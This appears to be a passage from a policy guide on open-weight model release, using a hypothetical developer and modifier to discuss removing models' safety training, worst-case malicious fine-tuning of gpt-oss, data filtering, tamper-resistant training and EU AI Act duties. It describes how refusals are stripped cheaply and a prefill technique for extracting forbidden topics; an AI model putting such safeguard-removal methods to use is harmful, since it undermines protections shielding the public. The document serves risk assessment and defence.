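Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) organise the risk in a similar way in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they wrote for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. The framework covers where people deploy the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do and how well society can withstand the result. They also observe that the largest models take so much computing power and skill to run and fine-tune that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

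How widely a modified model spreads depends heavily on how easy it is to get and use. 10a Labs found that Dolphin, a family of models with safety training removed, is used in 30% of the GitHub applications it identified. It attributes this mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama's library, where developers can add it with one command. Another 110 applications mention Telegram, where people with no technical skill can chat with such a model. A copy that nobody has compressed or listed in a convenient place will probably reach far fewer people.

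Corvid can estimate the overall chance of serious harm by multiplying the chance that someone removes Alder's safety training by the chance of serious harm if they do. If it puts these at 98% and 2%, the overall chance is 1.96%. Raising the chance of removal to 100% would add only 0.04 percentage points, but doubling the chance of harm after removal to 4% would double the total. For a popular model, Corvid should therefore put most of its effort into finding out what Alder could do without its safety training.

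### The last decision that one refusal can settle

The chance of removal saturates as a release attracts more modifiers, so one person's restraint eventually makes almost no difference to whether a version without safety training exists. With *p* at 0.8%, the first modifier adds 0.8 percentage points to that chance, the 101st adds about 0.36, and the 501st adds about 0.014.

If half of a thousand modifiers were persuaded to leave the model alone, the chance that at least one modifier removes the safety training would fall only from 99.97% to 98.2%. If nine-tenths were persuaded, it would still be 55%.

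Before release, by contrast, Corvid alone can prevent all derivatives of Alder by keeping the weights private, as long as nobody steals them. No individual can do that after release.

Only the chance of at least one removal levels off as the number of modifiers grows. The expected number of removals keeps rising, from about eight with a thousand modifiers to 80 with ten thousand. With more attempts, a version without safety training probably appears sooner, and the best one probably works better. Rules and action by platforms can still reduce the number of these versions or make them harder to find, even if they can't prevent the first.

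Corvid's refusal would also settle the matter only for Alder. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* points out that each developer decides whether to release based solely on its own judgement, with no shared standards. Developers therefore face the unilateralist's curse themselves. If five of them could publish models with the same dangerous ability, and publication had a true value of −1, at least one would publish 58% of the time. A developer that thinks it is the only one willing to release such a model should ask whether the others know something it doesn't.

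### Whether institutions already solve the problem

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it matters much in practice, because societies have long experience of restraining people who act alone. For example, a single city is unlikely to start altering the world's climate over everyone else's objections, because countries negotiate over such matters. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, since later trials are meant to catch any dangers.

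Armstrong thinks the curse remains serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He says future AI combines all three, but he explicitly excludes the AI of 2016.

Open-weight models fit Armstrong's exceptions better than his reassuring examples. Nothing like a drug trial takes place between Tom's upload and a user's download, although a hosting platform could introduce some checks. Armstrong also suggests that small companies need to worry less because regulators can more easily stop their products later. That doesn't apply to published weights, because closing Corvid down wouldn't recall the copies of Alder that people already have.

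### Whether acting alone is usually good

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects more directly. It lists people who did great good by acting without general approval, including Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The post argues that fear of punishment, loyalty and the difficulty of new ideas already hold people back, and that a general principle of conformity would hold them back further. It therefore recommends that people who want caution argue from specific harms.

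Bostrom and colleagues had conceded much of this, admitting it is "not at all clear" that following their principle throughout history would have been beneficial. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues offer several replies. One is that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. Another is that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.

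According to the 2013 working paper, if lone actors were merely lucky, people today should still adopt the principle. But if the curse was offsetting an excess of conformity that still exists, removing the curse could make things worse.

The forces that hold people back seem weak for safety removal. According to the LessWrong post, the most important is the difficulty of finding better ways to do things, but automated tools have made removing refusals easy. Modifiers can also publish under a false name and are rarely punished. The curse therefore has little excess conformity to offset. But the objection is right that the mathematics cannot establish that removal is harmful, so a releaser who wants to rely on the curse must first show that the model's safety training prevents something serious.

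### Whose idea of harm counts

People also disagree about which refusals deserve protection. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model to avoid subjects that China's government censors. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that R1 answered questions about these subjects with approved Communist Party messages. In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version it had retrained to answer those questions.

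*R1dacted* (2025), a study of R1's censorship, describes how Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 with 40,000 prompts in several languages. Perplexity reports in the model card for the retrained version, *R1 1776*, that it tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, using human and AI graders, and found its reasoning as good as the original's. The card at one point listed 57,030 downloads in a month and 25 derivatives.

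A Chinese regulator could say that R1 1776 had its safety training removed, while Perplexity says it removed censorship. In the terms of Bostrom and colleagues, they disagree about whether the act's value is positive or negative, and sharing evidence is unlikely to settle it. Someone who approves of R1 1776 should find the unilateralist's curse reassuring, because one willing company was enough to undo the censorship.

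The effect of the retraining was also less certain than the label suggests. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller version with 70 billion weights. They wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", so that it would continue the list. They then used each topic it named to search for more, and checked whether the model refused requests about them.

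The model's 8-bit quantized version refused ten groups of topics, including Taiwan and human rights, none of which the model refused at full precision. Quantization had brought back refusals that Perplexity had removed. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been serving the quantized version to customers, and the company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. An assessor should therefore test the exact file that people use.

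The 8-bit version also refused requests about weapons, fraud and human trafficking, so removing political censorship doesn't necessarily remove other safeguards. But this is weak evidence about the full-precision model, because the 8-bit version had kept political refusals that the full-precision model lacked.

Corvid can avoid much of this dispute by deciding exactly which event to forecast. If it counts the loss of any refusal, *p* will include a novelist who wants violent scenes and a company like Perplexity. If it counts only the loss of refusals about, for example, biological weapons, it can leave out anyone who retrains Alder on a narrow subject and keeps the other refusals, but it still has to count Tom, whose edit removed all of them.

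## Testing and protecting a model before release

Before publishing Alder, Corvid can partly find out what the model could do without its safety training by removing that training and testing the result. Many developers publish only the unmodified model's refusal rates.

### What a refusal test leaves out

In 2026, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, requests for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models refused outright in 57% of answers. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but helped anyway. They complied with 17% of requests when the user admitted to a harmful purpose, and with 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher.

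Two of the 27 models were modified versions whose makers had removed the safety training. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with all of them. Anyone can download models like these, so the refusal rate of an unmodified open-weight model is a poor measure of what a terrorist could get from it.

Refusal tests are still worth running because many users never modify a model, and the results give Siân a baseline for her fine-tuned version. But this test was easy to pass, since the testers asked each question once, with no follow-up, and covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse they had listed. The models would probably have complied more often with a persistent user.

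The testers judged that about a third of all answers gave real help beyond what a web search would return. In roughly another tenth, the model did not refuse outright but gave no such help. A releaser therefore needs to measure a model's ability to help separately from its willingness.

Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to try removing their own models' safeguards before release and to publish the results. It knew of no developer that had done this for a major open-weight release, but OpenAI had published a very similar test about a year earlier.

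### Worst-case fine-tuning

In worst-case fine-tuning, a developer trains a copy of its own model to be better at harmful tasks, to see how capable a hostile modifier could make it. OpenAI did this before releasing two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which it calls malicious fine-tuning.

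The developer first chooses which harm to test for, because training a copy of the model to be good at biology shows little about how well it could hack. OpenAI's safety policy tracks three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI tested its model for the first two but not for self-improvement, because it thought the model was far from dangerous in that area.

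The developer then decides what kind of attacker to imitate. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes settling six of the attacker's attributes in advance: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. He compares this to the analysis plans that medical researchers write before a trial.

OpenAI assumed an expert attacker who had good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. It did not specify a team size or deadline.

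Next, the developer trains the copy as the attacker would. The developer has to remove the refusals first, because otherwise it can't tell whether the copy doesn't know an answer or is refusing to give it. It then trains the copy in the chosen subject and teaches it to use tools such as a web browser.

Finally, the developer measures the copy's ability and compares it with that of closed models, existing open-weight models and human experts. The comparisons with other models show what help an attacker could already get by downloading an open-weight model or using a hosted closed one, perhaps by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. Human experts provide a standard that doesn't change when a competitor releases a new model.

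### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested only the larger of its two models. It trained a copy by rewarding answers to harmful requests until the refusal rate was close to zero, and the copy kept its general abilities. It then gave one version further training in biology and another in cybersecurity.

The human scores in the table come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and from Wallace and colleagues.

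| Biology test | Human score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | about 20% (experts) | Above |
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (strong expert), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| Virology problems | 40% (average) | Above |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert), 54% (higher expert baseline) | Below both |
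| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (strong expert) | Below |

A "strong expert" here is someone who did better than about 80% of the experts tested.

On the long questions, the version that OpenAI planned to publish scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned copy beat the experts. A developer that tested only the published version would have reported only the first score. The fine-tuned copy was weakest at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had added training data for that skill.

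OpenAI also compared the copy with o3, one of its strongest closed models at the time. It had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues found that the copy scored one point higher than o3 on practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the other biology tests. In the model card, o3 scores higher on practical knowledge as well. The results may differ because Wallace and colleagues used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss.

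Training in cybersecurity made little difference. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the copy's score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed about three points below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals did not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. A later model with better general abilities could therefore do much better at hacking without any special training.

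OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that tests AI models, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers saw a draft of the paper and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question its authors. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked as urgent, and added a test of laboratory troubleshooting as a result. One urgent recommendation it didn't fully follow was to let the model make several attempts at each task in every test and keep the best. OpenAI expected little gain from this.

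SecureBio also ran its own tests. On average, the fine-tuned copy performed about as well as o3. It scored 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, then the leading open-weight model, when R1 could also browse the web.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned copy did not reach High in either area, and the company published the weights. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available. The Centre for Future Generations counts hundreds of gpt-oss versions whose makers have since removed the model's refusals, and it criticises OpenAI for deciding by its own rules, without external oversight. The reviewers improved the test, but none of them had the power to stop the release.

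Wallace and colleagues list several limits of their test. The attacker never put back the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The software that let the model use tools was fairly basic, and most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. OpenAI didn't test whether real novices got further in a laboratory with the model than without it, and its worst-case training didn't cover fraud or planning ordinary terrorist attacks, which need much less expertise than a biological weapon.

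Even so, OpenAI went further than its competitors. The Centre for Future Generations notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations.

### How a worst-case test can mislead

A developer can most easily get a reassuring result by imitating a weak attacker, for example by only removing the refusals or by stopping training while the scores are still rising. Corvid could do this unintentionally, because it may have less money and skill than the attackers it worries about. Few organisations have OpenAI's training software. Corvid could ask a better-equipped outside group to do the training, or at least state that its result is a minimum estimate of what attackers could achieve.

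Tests should assume an attacker with the budget of the richest group likely to publish or use a modified model, even if that is millions of dollars. Most people who modify models are hobbyists, but once one well-funded group publishes its version, everyone else can use it.

Attackers' methods also improve after release, while the weights stay the same. Heretic made it easier to remove refusals from models published long before it existed. Better software for browsing or planning could likewise make an old model more useful to an attacker, which is why OpenAI describes its cybersecurity scores as probable lower bounds.

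Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but can't show it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic can still add safeguards to Claude if the tests missed something, but Corvid could not do the same for Alder.

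The choice of comparison models can also skew the results. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. During testing, two stronger open-weight models appeared, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. It then concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The same model would have looked like a bigger advance if OpenAI had used only the earlier comparison.

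OpenAI was right to include the new models, since an attacker could already download them. But if every developer reasons this way, the level of risk they accept keeps rising. Suppose experts score 60 on a test and the best open-weight model scores 40. Five developers then release models in turn, each 4 points better than the last. Each can truthfully say that it added very little, yet the fifth model matches the experts. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well. Corvid should therefore write down, before testing begins, a score above which it won't publish Alder, whatever its competitors have released.

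The comparison is also uneven, because OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the others. An attacker could fine-tune those too, so gpt-oss may have added less to attackers' capabilities than the scores suggest.

Comparisons with human experts also go out of date. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute found that models first matched the institute's experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later beat them by up to 60%. A statement that a model is "below expert level" should include the name and date of the test.

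### The gap between open and closed models

The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so releasers have little time to learn from closed models before publishing anything similar. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at four months in May 2026. Epoch AI calculates that this lag corresponded to 8 points on an index that combines many tests, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its estimate based on earlier models was three months and 7 points, so the gap on this index has not been shrinking steadily.

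The gap between open-weight and closed models appears to have narrowed for cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the open models are also much cheaper to run, and that AISI expects defenders to have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

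AISI and its American counterpart then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American systems. K3 also helped develop attacks without refusing, so anyone modifying it would have had few refusals to remove.

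The true gap may be wider than four months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It concludes that the gap is almost twice as wide as public tests suggest, which would make it nearly eight months. The post cautions that people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and a poor host can lower a model's score.

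The gap between closed and open-weight models helps show how much difference one release would make. If Alder were as good as the best closed models, publishing it would give the public that ability perhaps four to eight months early. If it were only as good as existing open-weight models, keeping it private would delay attackers very little. This estimate assumes that other developers keep publishing. If they all waited for stronger evidence, the gap would grow and everyone would have longer to prepare.

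Closed models can also serve as an early warning. In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry. With a lag of four to ten months, open-weight models of equal ability would have arrived between November 2025 and May 2026. This estimate is rough because researchers measured the lag in general ability and in hacking, and it may differ in biology. Still, a developer about to publish one of the strongest open-weight models in late 2026 can't rely on OpenAI's August 2025 finding and has to run its own test.

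If Corvid publishes now and a serious problem appears later, it can't take the model back, whereas waiting three months for tests that find nothing loses only that period's sales and benefits to users. Waiting makes the most sense when Corvid is unsure what testing will find, testing could settle the question, and no comparable model is already available.

### Filtering the training data

Because modifiers can remove refusals so easily, a releaser might prefer a model that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at the research group EleutherAI and AISI. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats.

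The filter worked in two stages. First, a program searched each document for words from a list of technical terms. More than 90% of documents contained at most one of these and passed without further checks. Then a small language model read the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back into the training data. The strictest version skipped the second stage and threw out every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

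O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of threat-related biology papers, over roughly 10,000 steps (updates of the weights). The models remained substantially resistant throughout. The researchers say that earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, rarely survive more than a few hundred steps and often fail within a few dozen.

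Three hundred million tokens is nearly six times what Nous Research used to retrain Qwen, but only about 1/1,800 of the data O'Brien and colleagues used to train their models. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. The researchers acknowledge that the resistance is modest in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. They think good data would be harder to get than computing time. The dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make and contained only fairly harmless material.

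Filtering also withstood training that was not intended to undo it. When the researchers trained the filtered models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, the models learned nothing new about biological threats. If Corvid had filtered Alder's training data, fine-tuning on Siân's clinical notes would probably not restore the missing knowledge unless the notes covered the same subjects.

But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer with each question, the filtered models did well. An attacker could supply such information by connecting the model to a search engine. The researchers point out that the attacker could also use the search engine directly, so the model might add little. It could add more if the useful information were scattered over many technical papers.

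Filtering training data seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained after filtering out toxic text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. A model doesn't need rare facts to write an insult or a scam email, so filtering can't do much to prevent either.

The researchers saw no loss of general ability, but their tests left out virology and medical genetics because these subjects overlap with the material they had removed. A filtered Alder might therefore be worse at questions about infectious diseases, which would matter to Siân's hospital. The experimental models were also weaker than commercial models of the same size, so it is uncertain how well the result would apply to a strong model.

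Filtering out only part of the harmful training data may achieve nothing. OpenAI removed some harmful material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability and was trained on the full amount. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, had tried to remove all the relevant documents.

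Corvid also has to decide on filtering before it trains a model. If Alder already exists, Corvid could only apply filtering by training it again from the beginning, at nearly the full cost.

### Tamper-resistant training and its critics

A developer can try to make a finished model's safeguards harder to undo. In one method, circuit breaking, the developer trains adapters so that harmful text produces activations perpendicular to the ones it produced before, while activations for harmless text stay the same. This is meant to scramble the information the model would need to answer. In another method, latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's activations during training to provoke the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to behave properly anyway.

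In ordinary tests, circuit breaking suppressed knowledge of biological threats about as well as filtering did. But the effect quickly disappeared when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on encyclopaedia text, which was not meant as an attack. A hospital or school that fine-tunes a model could therefore remove the protection by accident. Bengio and colleagues report a similar weakness in "unlearning", which tries to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. Researchers have reversed unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples.

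TAR, one of the best-known proposals, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to use it because it was expensive and delicate. They cite two groups who found that TAR did not reliably protect models against fine-tuning and also made them less fluent.

Such methods often look stronger than they are because their inventors test a narrow range of attacks. A defence may withstand one kind of fine-tuning but fail when someone changes the training data or trains for longer. Results also depend on the form of the questions. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, a direct attack on the filtered models' activations worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the models could not see the list of answers. The researchers suspect that the attack had taught the models to guess. On the original version of their biology test,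 always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They had to remove the questions that models could answer without reading them.

Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted the widest range of attacks. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use a passage containing the answer when an attacker supplied one. But none of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned them and supplied the passage, which an attacker could easily do.

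Evidence from 2026 gives little reason for more confidence. Young compared older and newer models and found no consistent improvement in resistance to abliteration. The Centre for Future Generations thinks it is far too early to dismiss tamper resistance and wants developers to invest more in it. That is a good argument for research, but Corvid has to decide about Alder with the methods that exist. It can reasonably use them to make removing safety training slower or more expensive, but it shouldn't publish a model that would be dangerous if they failed.

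### Releasing less, releasing later or not releasing

If the fine-tuned copy of Alder turns out to be too capable, Corvid still has other options.

| Choice | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a weaker model | Modifiers getting Corvid's best abilities | Users may prefer a competitor's stronger model |
| Stage access | Problems that appear while few people have the model | Delay, identity checks and the risk of a leak |
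| Keep the weights private | Public derivatives of any kind | Users can't run the model on their own machines, and outside researchers can't examine it fully |

Releasing a weaker model reduces the risk only if that model lacks the dangerous ability. A smaller model is also easier to run and modify at home, so more people may try to remove its safety training. Corvid would need to repeat the worst-case test on the smaller version, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss-20b.

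Under staged access, a developer might first offer a model as a hosted service, then give the weights to selected researchers, and later release them to the public. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations propose tiers of this kind in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), in which a developer opens a model further only when it has credible evidence that it can manage the risks. They have also suggested that in high-stakes fields only verified users might get the weights, for approved purposes.

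Some stages are easier to reverse than others. Corvid can close a hosted service, but it can't be sure of recovering weights it has given to a hundred laboratories. Hosting the model also reveals only what people try to do with the unmodified version, so it can't replace worst-case fine-tuning. The stages do little good unless Corvid decides beforehand which findings would stop it from moving to the next.

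Keeping the weights private mostly hurts people who would have used the model well, such as Siân's hospital. It also hurts Corvid, since a competitor may publish something similar. Corvid might still reasonably hold back, because a few months could be enough for software companies to fix the weaknesses that Alder can find. Its case for waiting would be weaker if equally capable models were already public.

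### What an outside assessor should ask for

A developer that has done this work should be able to give an assessor the following:

- **The models tested.** Results for every size and quantized version due for release, with the default instructions removed.
- **The attacker.** A description, written before testing, of the attacker's skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, budget and time.
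- **The removal of refusals.** Refusal rates and general ability before and after. If ability fell sharply, the developer may have damaged the copy and underestimated what a careful modifier could do.
- **The training record.** Scores over the course of the harmful training. If they were still rising at the end, the developer stopped too soon.
- **Tools and documents.** Results with web search, relevant papers and several attempts at each task.
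- **The comparisons.** The names and dates of the other models, whether the developer fine-tuned them too, and the scores of human experts on the same questions.
- **The limit.** The result that would have stopped the release, and proof that the developer chose it before seeing the scores.
- **Outside review.** What the reviewers saw, how long they had, which recommendations the developer rejected and whether anyone outside the company could delay the release.
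- **The safeguards.** Every attack tried against them, with the number of examples and training steps, including fine-tuning on harmless data. Tests by people who did not invent the safeguard deserve the most weight.
- **Filtering.** What the developer removed from the training data, how it checked the filter and which legitimate subjects suffered.
- **The gaps.** The harms that the developer did not test, and its reasons for leaving them out.
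- **The date.** When the tests ended, and which stronger models or new attack methods have appeared since.

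## Checking what the law asks of releasers and modifiers

Once Corvid knows what a hostile modifier could do with Alder, it has to find out what the law requires of it and of people like Tom who remove the refusals. Most current rules for AI models apply only above a set amount of training computation or revenue. Removing refusals takes so little computation that Tom usually falls outside these rules, and a company of Corvid's size often does too.

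### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Uploading the weights to a public site counts as putting the model on the market, even if the download is free, and the provider is the uploader, not the hosting platform. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can produce language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications).

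The Act doesn't specify when somebody who modifies such a model becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

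A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

For ordinary language models, the Commission accepts the estimate

*C* ≈ 6*PD*

where *C* is the number of operations, *P* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. A model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens therefore took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.

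| Change to the 8-billion-weight model | Operations | Distance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | At the threshold |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 500,000 times |
| Finding a refusal direction from 256 requests of 100 tokens | 4 × 10¹⁴ | About 600 million times |

The last row uses 2*PD*, because the modifier only runs the model and doesn't train it. The fallback threshold is about seven times lower for this model, but the fine-tuning run would still fall short of it by a factor of roughly 70,000.

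The Commission reasoned, plausibly, that anyone who uses a third of the original computation to modify a model will probably change it significantly. But far less computation can also change a model significantly. Qi and colleagues undid much of a model's safety training with ten examples. The compute test therefore misses practically every model whose safety training has been removed.

### Whether removing refusals is a "significant change"

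The wider wording might still cover changes that the compute test misses. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), from the law firm Orrick, points out that factors other than computation could make a change significant, and the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission intends to judge each case separately. If a modifier removed the refusals from one of the most powerful models, a regulator could argue that the model's systemic risk had changed significantly even though its abilities had not.

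The European Commission's published answers about the guidelines make that reading harder to defend. The Commission writes that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation, and that most fine-tuning will not qualify. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

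Tom is therefore unlikely to be a provider. His edit adds no capability, and Alder is too small to be presumed to have a systemic risk that the edit could increase. The Act also applies only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude a hobbyist who gives his work away.

Classing Tom as a provider would achieve little anyway. A modifier's duties cover only the modification, so he would have to document his edit, adopt a copyright policy and summarise any new training data. If he used a free and open-source licence, he could skip the documentation. He wouldn't have to restore the refusals or test how the model behaves without them.

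Someone who becomes the provider of a modified model with systemic risk has much heavier duties. They must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The meaning of "significant change" therefore matters most for the largest open-weight models.

### What stays with the original developer

Neither the Act nor the guidelines state who is responsible for a modification too small to make the modifier a new provider. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, except perhaps when the modifier markets the result under its own name. That exception could apply very widely on Hugging Face, where people normally publish derivatives from their own accounts.

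Orrick advises providers to protect themselves with contracts that, for example, require modifiers to report changes, allow audits and cover any fines they cause. Corvid could impose such terms on a corporate customer, but it could hardly impose them on strangers who download Alder.

Corvid could also lose the Act's open-source exemption by setting strict terms, because a qualifying licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission allows proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, so Corvid could probably forbid weapons work and keep the exemption. It would lose the exemption if it banned modification.

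The original provider's duties depend mainly on whether its model has systemic risk. The Act presumes that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If Corvid trained Alder's nine billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 8.1 × 10²³ operations, roughly a twelfth of the threshold. It would have needed about 185 trillion tokens to reach it. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

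Without such a designation, and with a free and open-source licence, Corvid's main duties under this part of the Act are to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act doesn't require Corvid to find out how easily someone could remove Alder's refusals.

Article 55 also requires the developer of a model with systemic risk, whatever the model's licence, to evaluate it with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The relevant part appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

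Under the Code, the developer's assessment must consider how it will release the model, how vulnerable the guardrails are to deliberate removal, and how many malicious people might misuse the model. The Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, so the developer can't test only the version it plans to publish. Its testing must also match the skill of the people it expects to misuse the model. For an open-weight release, this suggests that the tests should include worst-case fine-tuning.

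Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to distribute the model. Refusal training alone could hardly meet that standard in an open-weight model. A developer can also filter the training data or delay publishing the weights, which the Code lists as possible safeguards. Or it can try to show that the model would be acceptable even if it refused nothing, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer has committed not to proceed.

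A developer can skip independent evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, and if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. A closed model would therefore be a doubtful comparison for an open-weight one, even with identical test scores, because publishing the weights lets strangers remove the safeguards.

Some commitments continue after release. The developer monitors how people use the model, and the Code suggests watching software repositories and public forums and collecting information about licence breaches. The developer must also make it easy for modifiers to report serious incidents. It has two days to inform the Commission's AI Office if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days if it contributed to a death.

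It is less clear whether a version modified by someone else still counts as the developer's model for these purposes. The guidelines treat all later development by the original provider as part of the same model, but say that different considerations apply when others modify it. A cautious developer would report an incident either way, since the Code covers indirect involvement and doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

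Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and the Code partly reflects this by ending the duty to protect them from theft once they are public. But it also lists recalling a model among the possible responses to unacceptable risk.

Few companies have to do any of this. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the computation threshold within a few years.

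### What the Commission can enforce

The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

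The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the recipients of the safety requests, so outsiders can't tell whether it has asked any releaser about removed safeguards.

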